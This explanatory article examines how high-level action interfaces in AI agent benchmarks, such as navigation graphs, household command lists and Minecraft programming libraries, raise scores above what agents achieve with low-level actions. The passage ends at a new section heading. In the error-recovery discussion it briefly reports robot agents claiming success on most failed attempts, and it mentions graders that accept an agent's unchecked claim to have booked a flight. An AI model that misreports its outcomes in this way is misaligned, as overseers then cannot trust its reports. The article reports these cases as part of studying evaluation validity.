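# How high-level action interfaces in agent benchmarks inflate estimates of autonomous capability

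## What an action interface is and how it changes a score

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, receiving an observation, issuing an action and receiving the result until the task ends. Researchers measure what agents can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and companies and governments use the scores to judge how much an agent could do unaided in the world. A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so other software has to turn that text into a click, a keystroke or a robot's movement, and then turn the outcome into something the model can read. If that software offers a command such as "go to the kitchen", it also does the seeing and steering needed to get there, and the agent's score includes that work.

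Engineers call this software the harness or the scaffold, but usage has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the prompts, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, carries out its requests and stops it. It also notes a broader sense, in which the harness is everything except the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, formally defines this broader sense as three procedures: one builds the text the model receives at each turn, one executes the model's action and collects the result, and one ends the episode. An agent is then a model plus a harness, and the score measures the two together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the terms the same way.

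The action interface is the part of the harness that determines what the agent can observe and which actions it can issue. A high-level action is one command that stands for many physical or on-screen steps, carried out by software the agent did not write. A low-level action is a small step, such as a key press, a click at a coordinate or a 15-degree turn. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that changing the available commands or the feedback can alter the outcome even though the model's weights (the numbers set by training) do not change.

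### One errand at three levels

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) shows the difference with the task of adding a one-hour meeting to Google Calendar at 4 p.m. on 8 March. With a dentist's appointment as the meeting, the task might look like this at three levels (the commands, numbers and coordinates are illustrative).

At the highest level the calendar's developers have published a function, and the agent fills in the blanks:

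```
create_event(title="Dentist", date="8 March", start="16:00", end="17:00")
```

That is one action, and it returns a line of text as confirmation. The agent needs to know what the user wants but not what the calendar looks like.

At the middle level the agent receives a list of the elements on the screen. Once it has clicked a button named "Create", the list might include these:

```
[17] text field "Title"
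[19] date field "Date"     value "3 March"
[21] time field "Start"    value "10:00"
[22] time field "End"      value "11:00"
[24] button "Save"
```

Referring to elements by number, the agent types the title into 17, sets 19, 21 and 22, and clicks 24, for a total of six actions including the first click. Such a list usually comes from the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen made for assistive software such as screen readers. According to *Tactile* (2026), which builds a tool layer for computer-using agents on these descriptions, an element typically exposes its role, a readable name, its state (enabled, selected, expanded), the actions it supports and its position. The tree separates what an element is from where it appears. If a button supports a "press" action, software can trigger it directly, without moving a pointer to the button.

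At the lowest level, the agent receives a screenshot and has a mouse and a keyboard. It has to find the "Create" button, estimate its position (say 92 pixels from the left edge and 164 from the top), move the pointer there, press and release. A panel then opens somewhere on the screen. Clicking the date field opens a month grid, which may also show April 8 in grey near the bottom. Clicking the start time opens a list that shows the morning hours and needs scrolling. A direct route takes nine clicks, one scroll and typing the title. If each click counts as three actions (move, press and release) and the typing counts as one, the total is 29 actions.

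Even that count depends on the interface. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 34 browser games, breaks every agent's output down into the same few events (pointer move, button down, button up, key down, key up, scroll, wait), but its computer-use agents issue a whole click as one action. If a click counts as one action, the 29 actions shrink to 11. "Low-level" is a matter of degree, and a benchmark described as giving the agent "mouse and keyboard" can still bundle several of these events into one action.

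### What an interface can take over

The calendar function removes most of the work of using a calendar. It removes several kinds of work at once, while other interfaces remove only some of them.

- Perception is working out what is there from raw input. An element list states outright that a button is disabled; in a screenshot the agent has to make that out from a slightly paler grey.
- Grounding is linking an intended target ("the Save button") to the place or object on which to act. A model can describe a screenshot correctly and still click forty pixels too low.
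- Motor control is producing the movement itself, such as a drag along a slider or the closing of a gripper on a cup. For models that lack precise control, *GameWorld* supplies named actions like "move forward" and "jump", and a fixed parser translates each into the right key or mouse event.
- Timing is acting at the right moment. *GameWorld* pauses the game while the model computes, so that a slow model does not find its character already off the edge of the platform. Ouyang and colleagues also built an unpaused version, in which the delay becomes part of the task.
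- Locating oneself means knowing where one is in a building, on a game map or in a nest of menus. An interface that prints the current room or the player's coordinates hands over privileged information: facts about the environment that an agent in the real setting would have to find out.
- Recovery from errors means noticing that an action failed, working out why, and repairing the damage. A command may retry internally, or it may return the reason for the failure. In *LEAF* (2026), a test of robots under the control of AI agents, fresh agents restarted from the same failed attempts with different feedback, and naming the hidden cause of the failure helped them to recover.
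- Discovering which actions exist is the difficulty that test designers most easily overlook. A list of twelve commands tells the agent what is possible, and often what the designers thought the task needed.

A single command like "go to the kitchen" can cover nearly the whole list.

### A simple model of the effect

A rough formula shows how much the level of the actions can matter:

$$\text{success} = p(\text{plan}) \times q^{\,n}$$

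Here p(plan) is the probability that the agent arrives at the right plan, q is the probability that any one action in carrying it out succeeds, and n is the number of actions. The formula assumes that every action must succeed, that actions fail independently and at the same rate, and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

An agent that plans correctly 90% of the time and executes each action with 99% reliability has a 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 86%, chance of completing a task in 5 actions. If the same task takes 55 actions, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁵, or about 52%, because more actions can fail, even though the plan is no harder and each action is just as reliable. In tests of navigation by simulated robots, the number of actions differs by about this much between named moves and small physical steps. The same agent would complete the calendar errand 89% of the time with one command,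 85% with six element actions, and 67% with 29 mouse and keyboard events.

To get back to 86% with 55 actions, the agent would need a q of about 0.9991. Because it takes eleven times as many actions, its error rate per action would have to fall to an eleventh, from one in 100 to roughly one in 1,100.

By the same formula, an interface that requires few actions can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent plans worse, with p(plan) at 0.8, but executes each action correctly 99.9% of the time. Over 5 actions it scores 80%, below the first agent's 86%. Over 55 actions it scores 76%, and the first agent scores 52%. A benchmark with high-level actions mostly measures planning, which is worth measuring as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of the whole task.

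Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to ask how long a task a model can complete. Under these assumptions, the success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(q) steps. Half of all runs have failed by step 69 when q is 0.99, and by about step 693 when q is 0.999. They then tested execution alone by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its value in a dictionary in the prompt, and added that value to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when models answered without intermediate reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Models that reason before answering did far better, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A model can therefore fail to execute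 a correct plan it has been given, though q can also improve very fast.

The formula isolates the effect of length by holding p(plan) and q fixed while n changes, but a real change of interface changes all three. A click on a pixel is less reliable than a call to a named function, though a single key press may be more reliable than a compound command that can fail in five ways. A short list of commands also narrows the choice of plans, which probably raises p(plan).

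### Where independence fails

The formula q to the power n fits the data fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted several curves to agents' success on tasks of increasing length, and this geometric decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight showed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying near perfect up to a critical length and then dropping. The formula's assumption that steps are independent is still false, and it can make the estimate too high or too low.

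Agents correct mistakes, so the formula is too pessimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as only a baseline and adds a state between success and failure, in which a run has gone off track but can still recover. In the paper's illustration, an agent goes off track on 3% of steps and, once off track, fails permanently on 5% of steps. If it never recovers, its chance of surviving 100 steps is about 0.1. If it recovers on 25% of the steps it spends off track, the chance rises to about 0.6, even though its single-step accuracy is the same.

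*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs containing errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Completion was no higher when they recovered from only some errors (18.0%). Easier tasks presumably account for part of the gap between full recovery and none, since they make both recovery and completion more likely.

Other errors recur, and the formula can then overestimate success. An agent that misreads an icon will probably misread it again on the next try. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's own history and found that more errors in the history made the model less accurate at turn 100. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) used results on short tasks to forecast success on long ones. For Qwen3 30B, the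 forecast was 33.0% and the measured success rate was 22.2%. Agents often had enough information to notice their errors. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. In *LEAF*, robot agents claimed success on 85% of their failed attempts at two tasks where failure was hard to see.

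The action interface affects both whether errors recur and whether an agent recovers from them. A low-level interface gives the agent more chances to make mistakes and to check the environment again, but its attempts to fix a mistake can also fail. *LEAF* reports this for weaker models, whose motor control introduced new errors while they were fixing old ones.

The success rate also depends on how q varies between tasks. Suppose an agent is flawless on half of all tasks and has a q of 0.98 on the other half. Its average q is 0.99, but it executes 55 actions correctly in 66% of runs, where the formula gives 58%, because more of its errors fall in runs that would have failed anyway. Pooling the tasks then makes the risk of failure appear to fall as a task goes on. Toby Ord proposed a constant risk in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but withdrew the proposal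 in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. However, Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves from such pooled data cannot show whether the risk falls within a task or only differs between tasks. In his experiments on two open models, the same first steps were less accurate when the model had to do twice as many steps in total. So q may depend on n, and an estimate of q from short trials cannot safely be applied to long ones.

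### Inflated relative to what

The interface gap is the difference between one model's scores on the same task under two action interfaces. A gap alone does not mean that either score is wrong. Whether the higher score is inflated depends on the target setting, which is the real situation we want to learn about from the test. The score is inflated only if that setting lacks the help that the test supplied.

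Suppose the calendar agent scores 89% with the published function. If a company will deploy it with that same function, 89% is the right number and a test with screenshots is irrelevant. If the company wants an agent that can work any program on an employee's computer, including old accounting software with no published functions, 89% overstates what it will get. The same score has less external validity in the second case, meaning that the test result holds less well in the target setting. Functions exist only where developers have provided them, as Zhang, He and colleagues note, and makers of mobile apps often withhold them, while an agent that works through the screen can operate almost anything visible.

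The real-world settings a benchmark is meant to represent can also gain high-level actions. The same paper describes vendors who wrap an application's menus in a function such as "generate report", so that an agent no longer has to use the menus. Someone with enough skill and motive can write such a wrapper, and increasingly an agent can write its own. Deciding how much of this help a test should include is part of elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools, training and compute to bring out a model's best performance. The choice matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm or help someone to do it.

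Published scores seldom come with a stated target setting. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* and observe that people read such a number as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress, or a property of the agent to be deployed. Only the last reading is well defined. Neither figure is the definitive score for the model or for the field's progress.

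Scores can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to the interface. A model may have seen the answers in training, or a grader may accept an agent's claim that it booked a flight without checking whether a reservation exists. Removing high-level actions fixes neither problem, so a fair measurement of the interface gap uses the same tasks and grading for both interfaces.

A clumsy interface can also make a capable model look weak. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 55 desktop tasks with different harnesses. Two of the interfaces offer essentially the same help, since both show a screenshot and ask for clicks at coordinates. The first uses a single tool with positions on a scale from 0 to 999, while the second has a separate function for each action and takes positions in pixels. Moving from the first to the second cut the score of Qwen3.8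 Flash Next from 81.64 to 28.90 and raised that of Kimi K3 from 32.72 to 87.66.

On one task, inserting an audio file into a presentation, Qwen put its coordinates in square brackets where the pixel interface required plain whole numbers. The harness rejected the response three times without giving a reason, and the run ended with a score of zero before Qwen had clicked anything. When Zhao and colleagues added error messages, the model corrected the format and finished the task. With such messages, across all harnesses, it produced a valid response within three attempts in 98.70% of the decisions where its first response was invalid. Without them, the formula's q for the first action of the audio task was close to zero because of a formatting error unrelated to using a computer.

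The strongest model in that comparison, GPT-6 Astra, was much less sensitive to the harness. Across 126 harness configurations, the middle 80% of its average scores lay between 84 and 94. The same range was 33 to 91 for Kimi K3 and 52 to 88 for Claude Fable 5, so a highly capable model can still be sensitive to the harness.

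## Robots in simulation: named moves against small physical steps

Researchers have tested navigation agents on the same written directions, in the same buildings, with two very different sets of actions. In the original task, Room-to-Room (2018), an agent starts inside a simulated building and receives human-written directions, such as to go down the hall, turn left at a desk and stop by the kettle in the kitchen. It succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. Researchers care most about scores in "unseen" buildings, which the agent did not encounter in training.

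The buildings come from Matterport3D, a set of 90 real interiors recorded in about 10,800 panoramic photographs. Room-to-Room turns the camera positions into a graph, linking two positions wherever a person could walk from one to the other. To move, the agent sees the panorama from its current position and picks a neighbouring position, on average 2.25 metres away, and the simulator puts it there. A typical route takes four to six moves.

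### The same directions without the graph

In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) moved these directions into continuous space, where an agent can stand on any free patch of floor. They wanted to remove three assumptions that the graph had built into the task.

- Known topology: the list of neighbouring positions tells the agent which directions lead somewhere, even in an unseen building. A doorway that the agent has failed to notice still appears as an option.
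- Oracle navigation: every hop succeeds. The agent crosses several metres, around furniture if need be, without steering and without the stream of badly framed views that a moving robot's camera would produce.
- Perfect localization: the agent always has its exact position and heading, and most systems use them to work out the geometry of the route. A real robot has to estimate both, which is difficult indoors.

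In the terms of the previous section, the hop is a high-level action, while the layout and the position are privileged information.

The continuous version runs on 3D models of the same interiors. The agent is a cylinder 1.5 metres tall and 20 centimetres wide, with a single forward-facing camera that records colour and depth. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or stop. It isn't given a map or its own position, and it can get stuck against a table. An average route takes about 56 actions. One set of directions that takes three hops on the graph took the agent 62 actions. An instruction like "turn left" is also harder to carry out, because the agent has to keep turning, 15 degrees at a time, until the hallway comes into view.

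Krantz and colleagues' best agent succeeded in 32% of episodes in unseen buildings and 37% in familiar ones. The best graph-trained system in their comparison succeeded in 47% of episodes in the unseen validation buildings. The change of interface also affected which training methods appeared to help. Adding machine-written directions to the training data and teaching the agent to estimate its own progress had both raised scores on the graph. In continuous space, each lowered the score when Krantz and colleagues applied it alone, although their best agent used both.

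### What a blind walker scores

Agents sometimes succeed by luck, and the interface affects how often. To measure this, Krantz and colleagues built a walker with no sensors or training. It picks a random direction, takes 37 steps forward and stops. In unseen buildings it reached the goal about 3% of the time. A similar walker on the graph had succeeded 16.3% of the time.

Blind walking works that often on the graph because every option leads to a place where a person can stand, and the walker never hits anything. The links run along halls and through doorways, so a walker that keeps hopping in one direction follows the layout of the building without perceiving it. Nearly all routes also need about the same number of hops, which means that a walker that stops after five or so has gone roughly the right distance. In continuous space, 37 steps should cover 9.25 metres, but the blind walker covered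 3.71 metres on average in unseen buildings because it got stuck against walls and furniture.

Neither walker sees, plans or reads the directions, so skill cannot explain the 13-point difference between their scores. Krantz and colleagues caution that the two scores are not directly comparable, since the walkers and the sets of routes differ somewhat. Even so, the difference is large enough to show that the graph considerably raises the score of an agent with no navigation skill.

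A trained agent can learn to do without some of the help that the graph provides. Krantz and colleagues trained a simple agent in continuous space without directions, and it succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 20% for the same design with directions. The agent without directions had presumably learned to move through a building without getting stuck and to go about as far as routes usually go. A walker on the graph gets nearly the same score without learning anything. Without depth images, the simple agent's success rate fell to 4%, close to the blind walker's, so most of its success depended on avoiding obstacles.

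Krantz and colleagues also tested their best agent on the original task. The agent walked its routes in continuous space, and they converted each path into a sequence of graph positions and submitted the results to the public Room-to-Room leaderboard. The leaderboard reports SPL, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives a successful run less credit the longer its detour. The agent scored 0.21, compared with 0.38 for a graph-trained agent with a similar design and 0.47 for the best system in the comparison.

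The conversion put the continuous agent at a disadvantage. About a fifth of the original routes are impassable in the 3D models, so the agent fails them by default. The scan may have left a hole in the floor, or someone may have moved a chair between photographs. Other routes convert badly because some parts of a building have few camera positions. Together, these problems lowered the agent's validation score by about 10 points. Adding those points back brings the score to 0.31, still 7 points behind the similar design. The agents also differed in their training and cameras, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to the graph.

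### Real robots have planners too

A defender of the graph can reply that no robot needs a language model to choose every quarter-metre step, because real robots carry software that plans a path around obstacles, controls the wheels and estimates the robot's position. Krantz and colleagues also raise this point, and grant that choosing nearby waypoints may be the proper level of control for a language-guided agent. A graph score would then be close to what a real robot achieves, provided that the robot's software moves it between waypoints nearly as perfectly as the simulator does.

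Krantz and Lee (2022), in *Sim-2-Sim Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, measured how far that is true. They took an agent designed for the graph and moved it into continuous space in stages, each time replacing some of the simulator's help with software a robot could run. They also retrained the agent on images from the 3D models, which are blurrier than the photographs. The agent's success rates in unseen buildings were as follows.

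| What the agent had to work with | Success |
|---|---|
| The original task on the graph | 61% |
| Passable routes and 3D-model images, still teleporting between graph positions | 60% |
| Graph positions and a perfect navigator that takes small steps | 60% |
| Graph positions and a realistic navigator | 55% |
| Graph positions rounded to a coarse grid, and a realistic navigator | 49% |
| Positions that a trained model proposes, and a realistic navigator | 41% |
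| The same, after further training of the agent on such proposals | 43% |

With a perfect navigator that knew the floor plan, the agent did as well in quarter-metre steps as by teleporting, so the small steps did not themselves reduce performance. The formula in the previous section implies the same: a longer chain of actions reduces performance only if the individual actions can fail.

Replacing the perfect navigator with a realistic one, which builds a small map from depth images and steers by it, lowered the success rate by 5 points. If a route takes five hops and each has to succeed, that loss corresponds to about 98% reliability per hop. Most hops went as well as they did with the perfect navigator, but errors of more than half a metre were 15 times as common.

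Removing the navigation graph, which lists the places an agent can go next, lowered the score by 12 points. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such graph, so Krantz and Lee trained a model to propose up to five nearby destinations from a panorama and a laser scan. Half of the drop appeared when they rounded the true graph positions to the model's output grid, before they used any of the model's own proposals.

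Stairs were a particular weakness. Routes that climb or descend at least a metre accounted for about half of the 12 points. On the graph, these routes were easier than flatter ones, with 68% success against 57%. Krantz and Lee suspect this is because a position on a staircase has few neighbours to choose between. In continuous space the same routes were harder, with 19% success against 48%, because the model often failed to propose a destination up or down the stairs. A developer who set priorities using graph scores would therefore have worked on stairs last.

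Part of the 18-point loss arises because an agent is more likely to succeed by chance on the graph. If the blind walkers' success rates, 16.3% on the graph and 3% in the continuous setting, are the rates of success by chance, then the agent solved 53% of the graph routes that chance would have missed and 41% of the continuous ones, a gap of 12 points. This correction is rough because the walkers did not run on matched sets of routes, but it suggests that about a third of the 18-point loss comes from the graph's higher rate of chance success.

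High-level commands can still be a useful way to build robots. The transferred agent scored 44% on the official test set, compared with 32% for the best earlier agent, which had trained entirely in continuous space. The transferred agent needed 12 hours of additional training, whereas the earlier agent had used more than 7,000 GPU hours.

### An office with and without a map

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) tested the same defence on a physical robot. They connected a graph-trained agent to a TurtleBot2, a low-cost wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a 360-degree camera. The agent chose each waypoint, and standard robotics software planned and drove the path to it. They ran the robot in a 325-square-metre office that the agent had not seen in training. They also scanned the office to build a simulated copy, and collected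 111 sets of directions, which people could follow 93% of the time.

In the simulated copy, the agent succeeded on 55.9% of the directions. On the robot, it succeeded on 46.8% when it had the graph of the office and a floor map made in advance, and on 22.5% with neither.

With the map and graph, the planners were reliable enough for the defence to hold. Over several hundred hops, the robot had no collisions and never failed to reach a waypoint, even though the office had gaps of only 80 to 90 centimetres between pieces of furniture. The agent scored 9 points lower than in simulation because its visual input was different. Anderson and colleagues attribute about 4 of those points to the robot's cheaper camera and about 5 to views from positions slightly off the ones in the graph.

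The version without a map took away two kinds of help at once. The robot had to build its floor map from scratch for every set of directions, and it had to choose among waypoints that a trained model proposed. It had its first collisions, with a table and a chair. Anderson and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the drop in performance to the waypoints. In a separate check at the graph's positions, only 29% of the proposals were within half a metre of a true neighbour. The robot tried to drive down a spiral staircase, and it overlooked narrow gaps between bookshelves that it could have passed through. Their explanation agrees with Krantz and Lee's result in simulation, where choosing destinations reduced performance more than twice as much as driving to them.

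The defence therefore holds for moving from one known point to the next, but not for finding out where one can go. If a robot will work for years in one building, somebody can map the building and mark the waypoints, and the graph score overstates the robot's performance only modestly. For a robot that arrives in an unfamiliar house, the simulated score in this experiment was two and a half times too high.

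Agents that learn to take small steps from the start may lose less performance when moved to a physical robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) describes one such agent on a robot that steers like a car and has no graph or 360-degree view. After additional training on real images, it lost about 19% on SPL and 12% on a measure of how closely it followed the intended path. In Anderson and colleagues' office test, SPL for the robot without a map fell from 0.54 to 0.22. The two tests used different buildings, and only the more recent agent had trained on real data, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

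### Continuous navigation in 2026

Success rates in continuous space have roughly doubled since 2020. *Verify then Steer* (Hou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares recent systems in the unseen validation buildings. NaVILA (2025) reaches 54.0%, and AwareVLN (2026) reaches 65.4%. Adding the paper's method for recovering from wrong turns to AwareVLN raises its success rate to 68.5%, the highest in the comparison. These systems take visual input only from one forward-facing colour camera.

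These scores may slightly overstate the systems' ability. *PoseVLN* (2026) explains that its 64.6% comes from the validation buildings because the organisers retired the official test server in January 2026. Developers can test on those buildings as often as they like and keep the version that scores best.

Scores on the graph have risen as well. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that scores 77% on the graph and 60% in continuous space, a gap of 17 points. For BEVBert, a method from 2023, the scores are 75% and 59%, a gap of 16 points. The gap was 18 points for the agent of Krantz and Lee in 2022. Between 2022 and 2026, scores in both settings rose by about 16 points, so the gap hardly changed.

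That holds for agents that choose among waypoints. The simulator supplies the waypoints in the graph version, but in continuous space the agent or an added component has to predict them. *P3Nav* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and presents a system that predicts waypoints and reaches 62%. The leading systems in Hou and colleagues' comparison do not choose from a list of waypoints. Instead, a model takes in images and text and writes out its next movement, such as a 15-degree turn, which software converts into small steps. These results come without graph scores, so the interface gap for such systems is unknown. Their best score is above the 61% that Krantz and Lee's agent achieved on the graph but below the 77% of the best graph agent in Huang and colleagues' tests.

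The two settings also differ in how an agent recovers from a wrong turn. On the graph, Huang and colleagues' agent can choose any place it passed up earlier, and the system takes it there by the shortest known path, so going back through three rooms takes one decision. When they forced the agent to make wrong moves at random, its success rate fell only from 76.4% to 75.5%.

In continuous space, the agent first has to notice that it is lost. Hou and colleagues examined 100 failed runs of a system called NaVIDA. They used the model's attention, a measure of which parts of its input it draws on, to see which part of the directions it was following. In failed runs where attention had moved to the end of the directions, the agent had closed an average of only 18% of the distance to the goal, compared with 80% in successful runs. In one failed run, the agent mistook a tan couch for a different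 one and left the route. It then treated the rooms it passed as the ones in the directions, and stopped indoors when it reached the instruction to wait outside the house.

To test whether the off-route views were responsible, Hou and colleagues replaced them with plain grey images. In over 91% of cases, attention moved back towards earlier parts of the directions. Their remedy uses a detector that reads the model's internal activations when the agent proposes to stop. If the detector finds signs of failure, the system deletes older images from the agent's memory and lets the agent continue. This raised NaVIDA's success rate from 61.4% to 67.0%. Overruling the decision to stop without deleting any images raised it only to 63.3%.

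The continuous benchmark still gives agents some help. They slide along an obstacle when they hit it at an angle, according to *SC2-WM* (2026), whereas a real robot might stop dead or tip over. RxR-CE, a companion benchmark with longer directions, forbids sliding and gives the agent a wider body. Scores also depend on how a model's output is converted into movement. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports that one model with fixed weights scored 27.3% on the English part of RxR-CE with one output format and 41.2% with another. Both formats used the same small steps and the same directions, yet the 14-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between the graph and continuous space.

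### General-purpose models in EmbodiedBench

Most of the agents above were trained specifically to navigate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EMBODIEDBENCH*, tested general-purpose models that accept images and text, on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. Two of the environments use high-level actions:

- EB-ALFRED consists of household chores. The agent chooses from a list of 171 to 298 commands such as "find an apple", "pick up" and "slice".
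- EB-Habitat consists of rearranging objects in a home, with 70 commands. The agent can travel only to furniture and other places that hold objects, so it may have to visit several to find what it needs.

The other two use low-level actions:

- EB-Navigation asks for an object such as a laptop, which the agent reaches by moving a fixed distance, turning, or tilting the camera.
- EB-Manipulation has the agent control a robotic arm by writing seven numbers for each action: three for position, three for orientation and one to open or close the gripper.

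Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models without any images. The success rates, in per cent, include those blind runs.

| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 68.0 | 44.7 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 56.3 | 24.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o without images | 58.0 | 56.0 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
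| GPT-4o mini | 24.0 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini without images | 31.3 | 36.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

The household and robotic-arm tasks differ in more than their interfaces, so the fall from about 60% on the former to under 30% on the latter can't be attributed to the interface alone. Slicing an apple in a kitchen and placing a block with an arm have different goals and criteria for success, and the agents had up to 30 steps for the household tasks but only 15 for the arm. GPT-4o also did about as well at low-level navigation as at the household tasks, so small steps alone do not explain the low scores with the arm.

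The runs without images are a fairer comparison because they test the same model on the same tasks. Without images, GPT-4o lost 70% of its score in navigation and 44% with the arm. Its household scores changed by 3 points or less, and in EB-ALFRED it did slightly better without images. GPT-4o mini shows much the same pattern, except that its scores with the arm are too low, with or without images, to show a difference.

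A model can do household chores in EB-ALFRED without images because commands such as "find an apple" locate the object and take the agent to it. The list of commands also names the objects, and when an action fails, the simulator returns a text message that may include the reason. On a basic subset of the tasks, removing those messages lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. GPT-4o lost fewer points when its images were removed. A high score on these chores is evidence that a model can put steps in the right order, but hardly any evidence that it can use a camera.

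The argument that real robots have planners to carry out high-level commands is weaker here than in navigation. The office experiment found that a path planner can drive a robot to a known point with high reliability. But "find an apple" requires software that searches a home, recognises the apple and approaches it, and "pick up" requires a grasp that works on whatever object is there. An EB-ALFRED score carries over to a robot only to the extent that these components work as reliably as the simulator's commands.

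Even the robotic arm tasks include aids, because Yang and colleagues found that controlling the arm directly was too hard for the models. They drew numbered boxes around the objects in the image and supplied estimates of the objects' positions. The position estimates may be why GPT-4o could complete 16% of the tasks blind. On the basic subset, removing the boxes lowered GPT-4o from 39.6% to 27.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 37.5% to 29.2%. The tasks, models and actions stayed the same, so these losses of 12.5 and 8.3 points are true interface gaps, caused by a change in what the agent observes.

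An analysis of 110 failed GPT-4o runs is consistent with this. Perception errors made up 4% of the failures in EB-ALFRED and 33% of those with the arm. Planning errors were the largest group in both, at 55% and 44%, but the label covers different problems. In EB-ALFRED, the planning error was usually a missing step or an invalid command. With the arm, it was usually a badly estimated gripper position, which is closer to what the previous section calls a failure of grounding or motor control.

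All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and several generations have replaced them since, so their scores are out of date as estimates of what AI can do with a robotic arm. The finding about images will probably last longer because it depends on the commands, and "find an apple" would do the same thing for a stronger model as it does for GPT-4o.

### A physical test with the controller left out

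Many current robots divide the work as the defence describes. A language model does the high-level reasoning, and a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a short instruction into movements, does the low-level control. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests the language model in such a robot separately from the controller. In effect, it keeps the high-level commands and moves the test from simulation to a physical robot.

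The best language model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%, which suggests that motor control is not the only obstacle to making language models useful in robots. The models had the most trouble with multi-step spatial planning and social understanding, neither of which depends on how precisely a wheel or a gripper moves. The household environments in EmbodiedBench may therefore have left out social understanding as well as seeing and steering, since a simulated kitchen contains no people whose behaviour the agent has to interpret.

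The 40% also leaves out errors by the robot's controller, such as dropping things or missing a doorway, which would lower a complete robot's score further. The result dates from October 2025 and predates the current models. Sharrock and colleagues tested one obvious remedy, using language models with extra training in reasoning about the physical world, but those models scored no better.

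## Minecraft: playing through a programming library or through the screen

Minecraft generates a new world of cubic blocks for each new game. Players dig up materials and make tools from them, and each grade of tool (wood, stone, iron, diamond) lets them dig up the material for the next. They can choose their own goals, though the game has an ending of sorts, which is killing a monster called the Ender Dragon. Researchers test agents in Minecraft because even getting one diamond requires a long chain of earlier steps.

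Agents play Minecraft through two very different action interfaces. Some agents see the screen and use the keyboard and mouse, as a person does. Most agents built on language models never see the screen, and instead write short programs and read the text that comes back, such as their position, health, inventory or why the program failed.

The programs usually call PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source JavaScript library for building Minecraft bots. It connects directly to the game's server and can find any nearby block in milliseconds, move the player, dig, craft and fight. Optional plugins plan routes around obstacles, collect blocks, aim a bow and feed the player automatically.

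### One command and what it replaces

Suppose an agent needs three pieces of iron ore. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, gave their agent a routine for this, so it only has to write one line:

```
await mineBlock(bot, "iron_ore", 3);
```

The routine first uses Mineflayer to find iron ore up to 32 blocks away in every direction. It then passes the positions to a plugin that moves the character to each block, digs it out and picks up what falls. A person playing through the screen has to do much more to collect the same ore.

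| Part of the job | The command | A player at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the ore | Looks up its coordinates | Finds a cave or digs a tunnel, lights it with torches and looks for beige specks in grey stone |
| Getting there | Plans a route and walks it | Holds down the forward key, steers with the mouse, jumps up ledges and watches for drops and lava |
| Digging | Digs the block at the given coordinates | Selects a suitable pickaxe, points the crosshair at the block and holds the mouse button until it breaks |
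| Picking up | Moves to the dropped item | Notices where the item fell and walks over it |

Playing through the screen also takes far more actions. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) describes an interface in which the agent acts 20 times a second, using 20 buttons and a mouse. The mouse turns the player's view or, when a menu is open, moves a cursor. At that rate, a five-minute search for iron takes 6,000 actions. The agent in *GROW* (2026) gets only 640-by-360-pixel images, with no coordinates or other game data.

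### Seeing through rock

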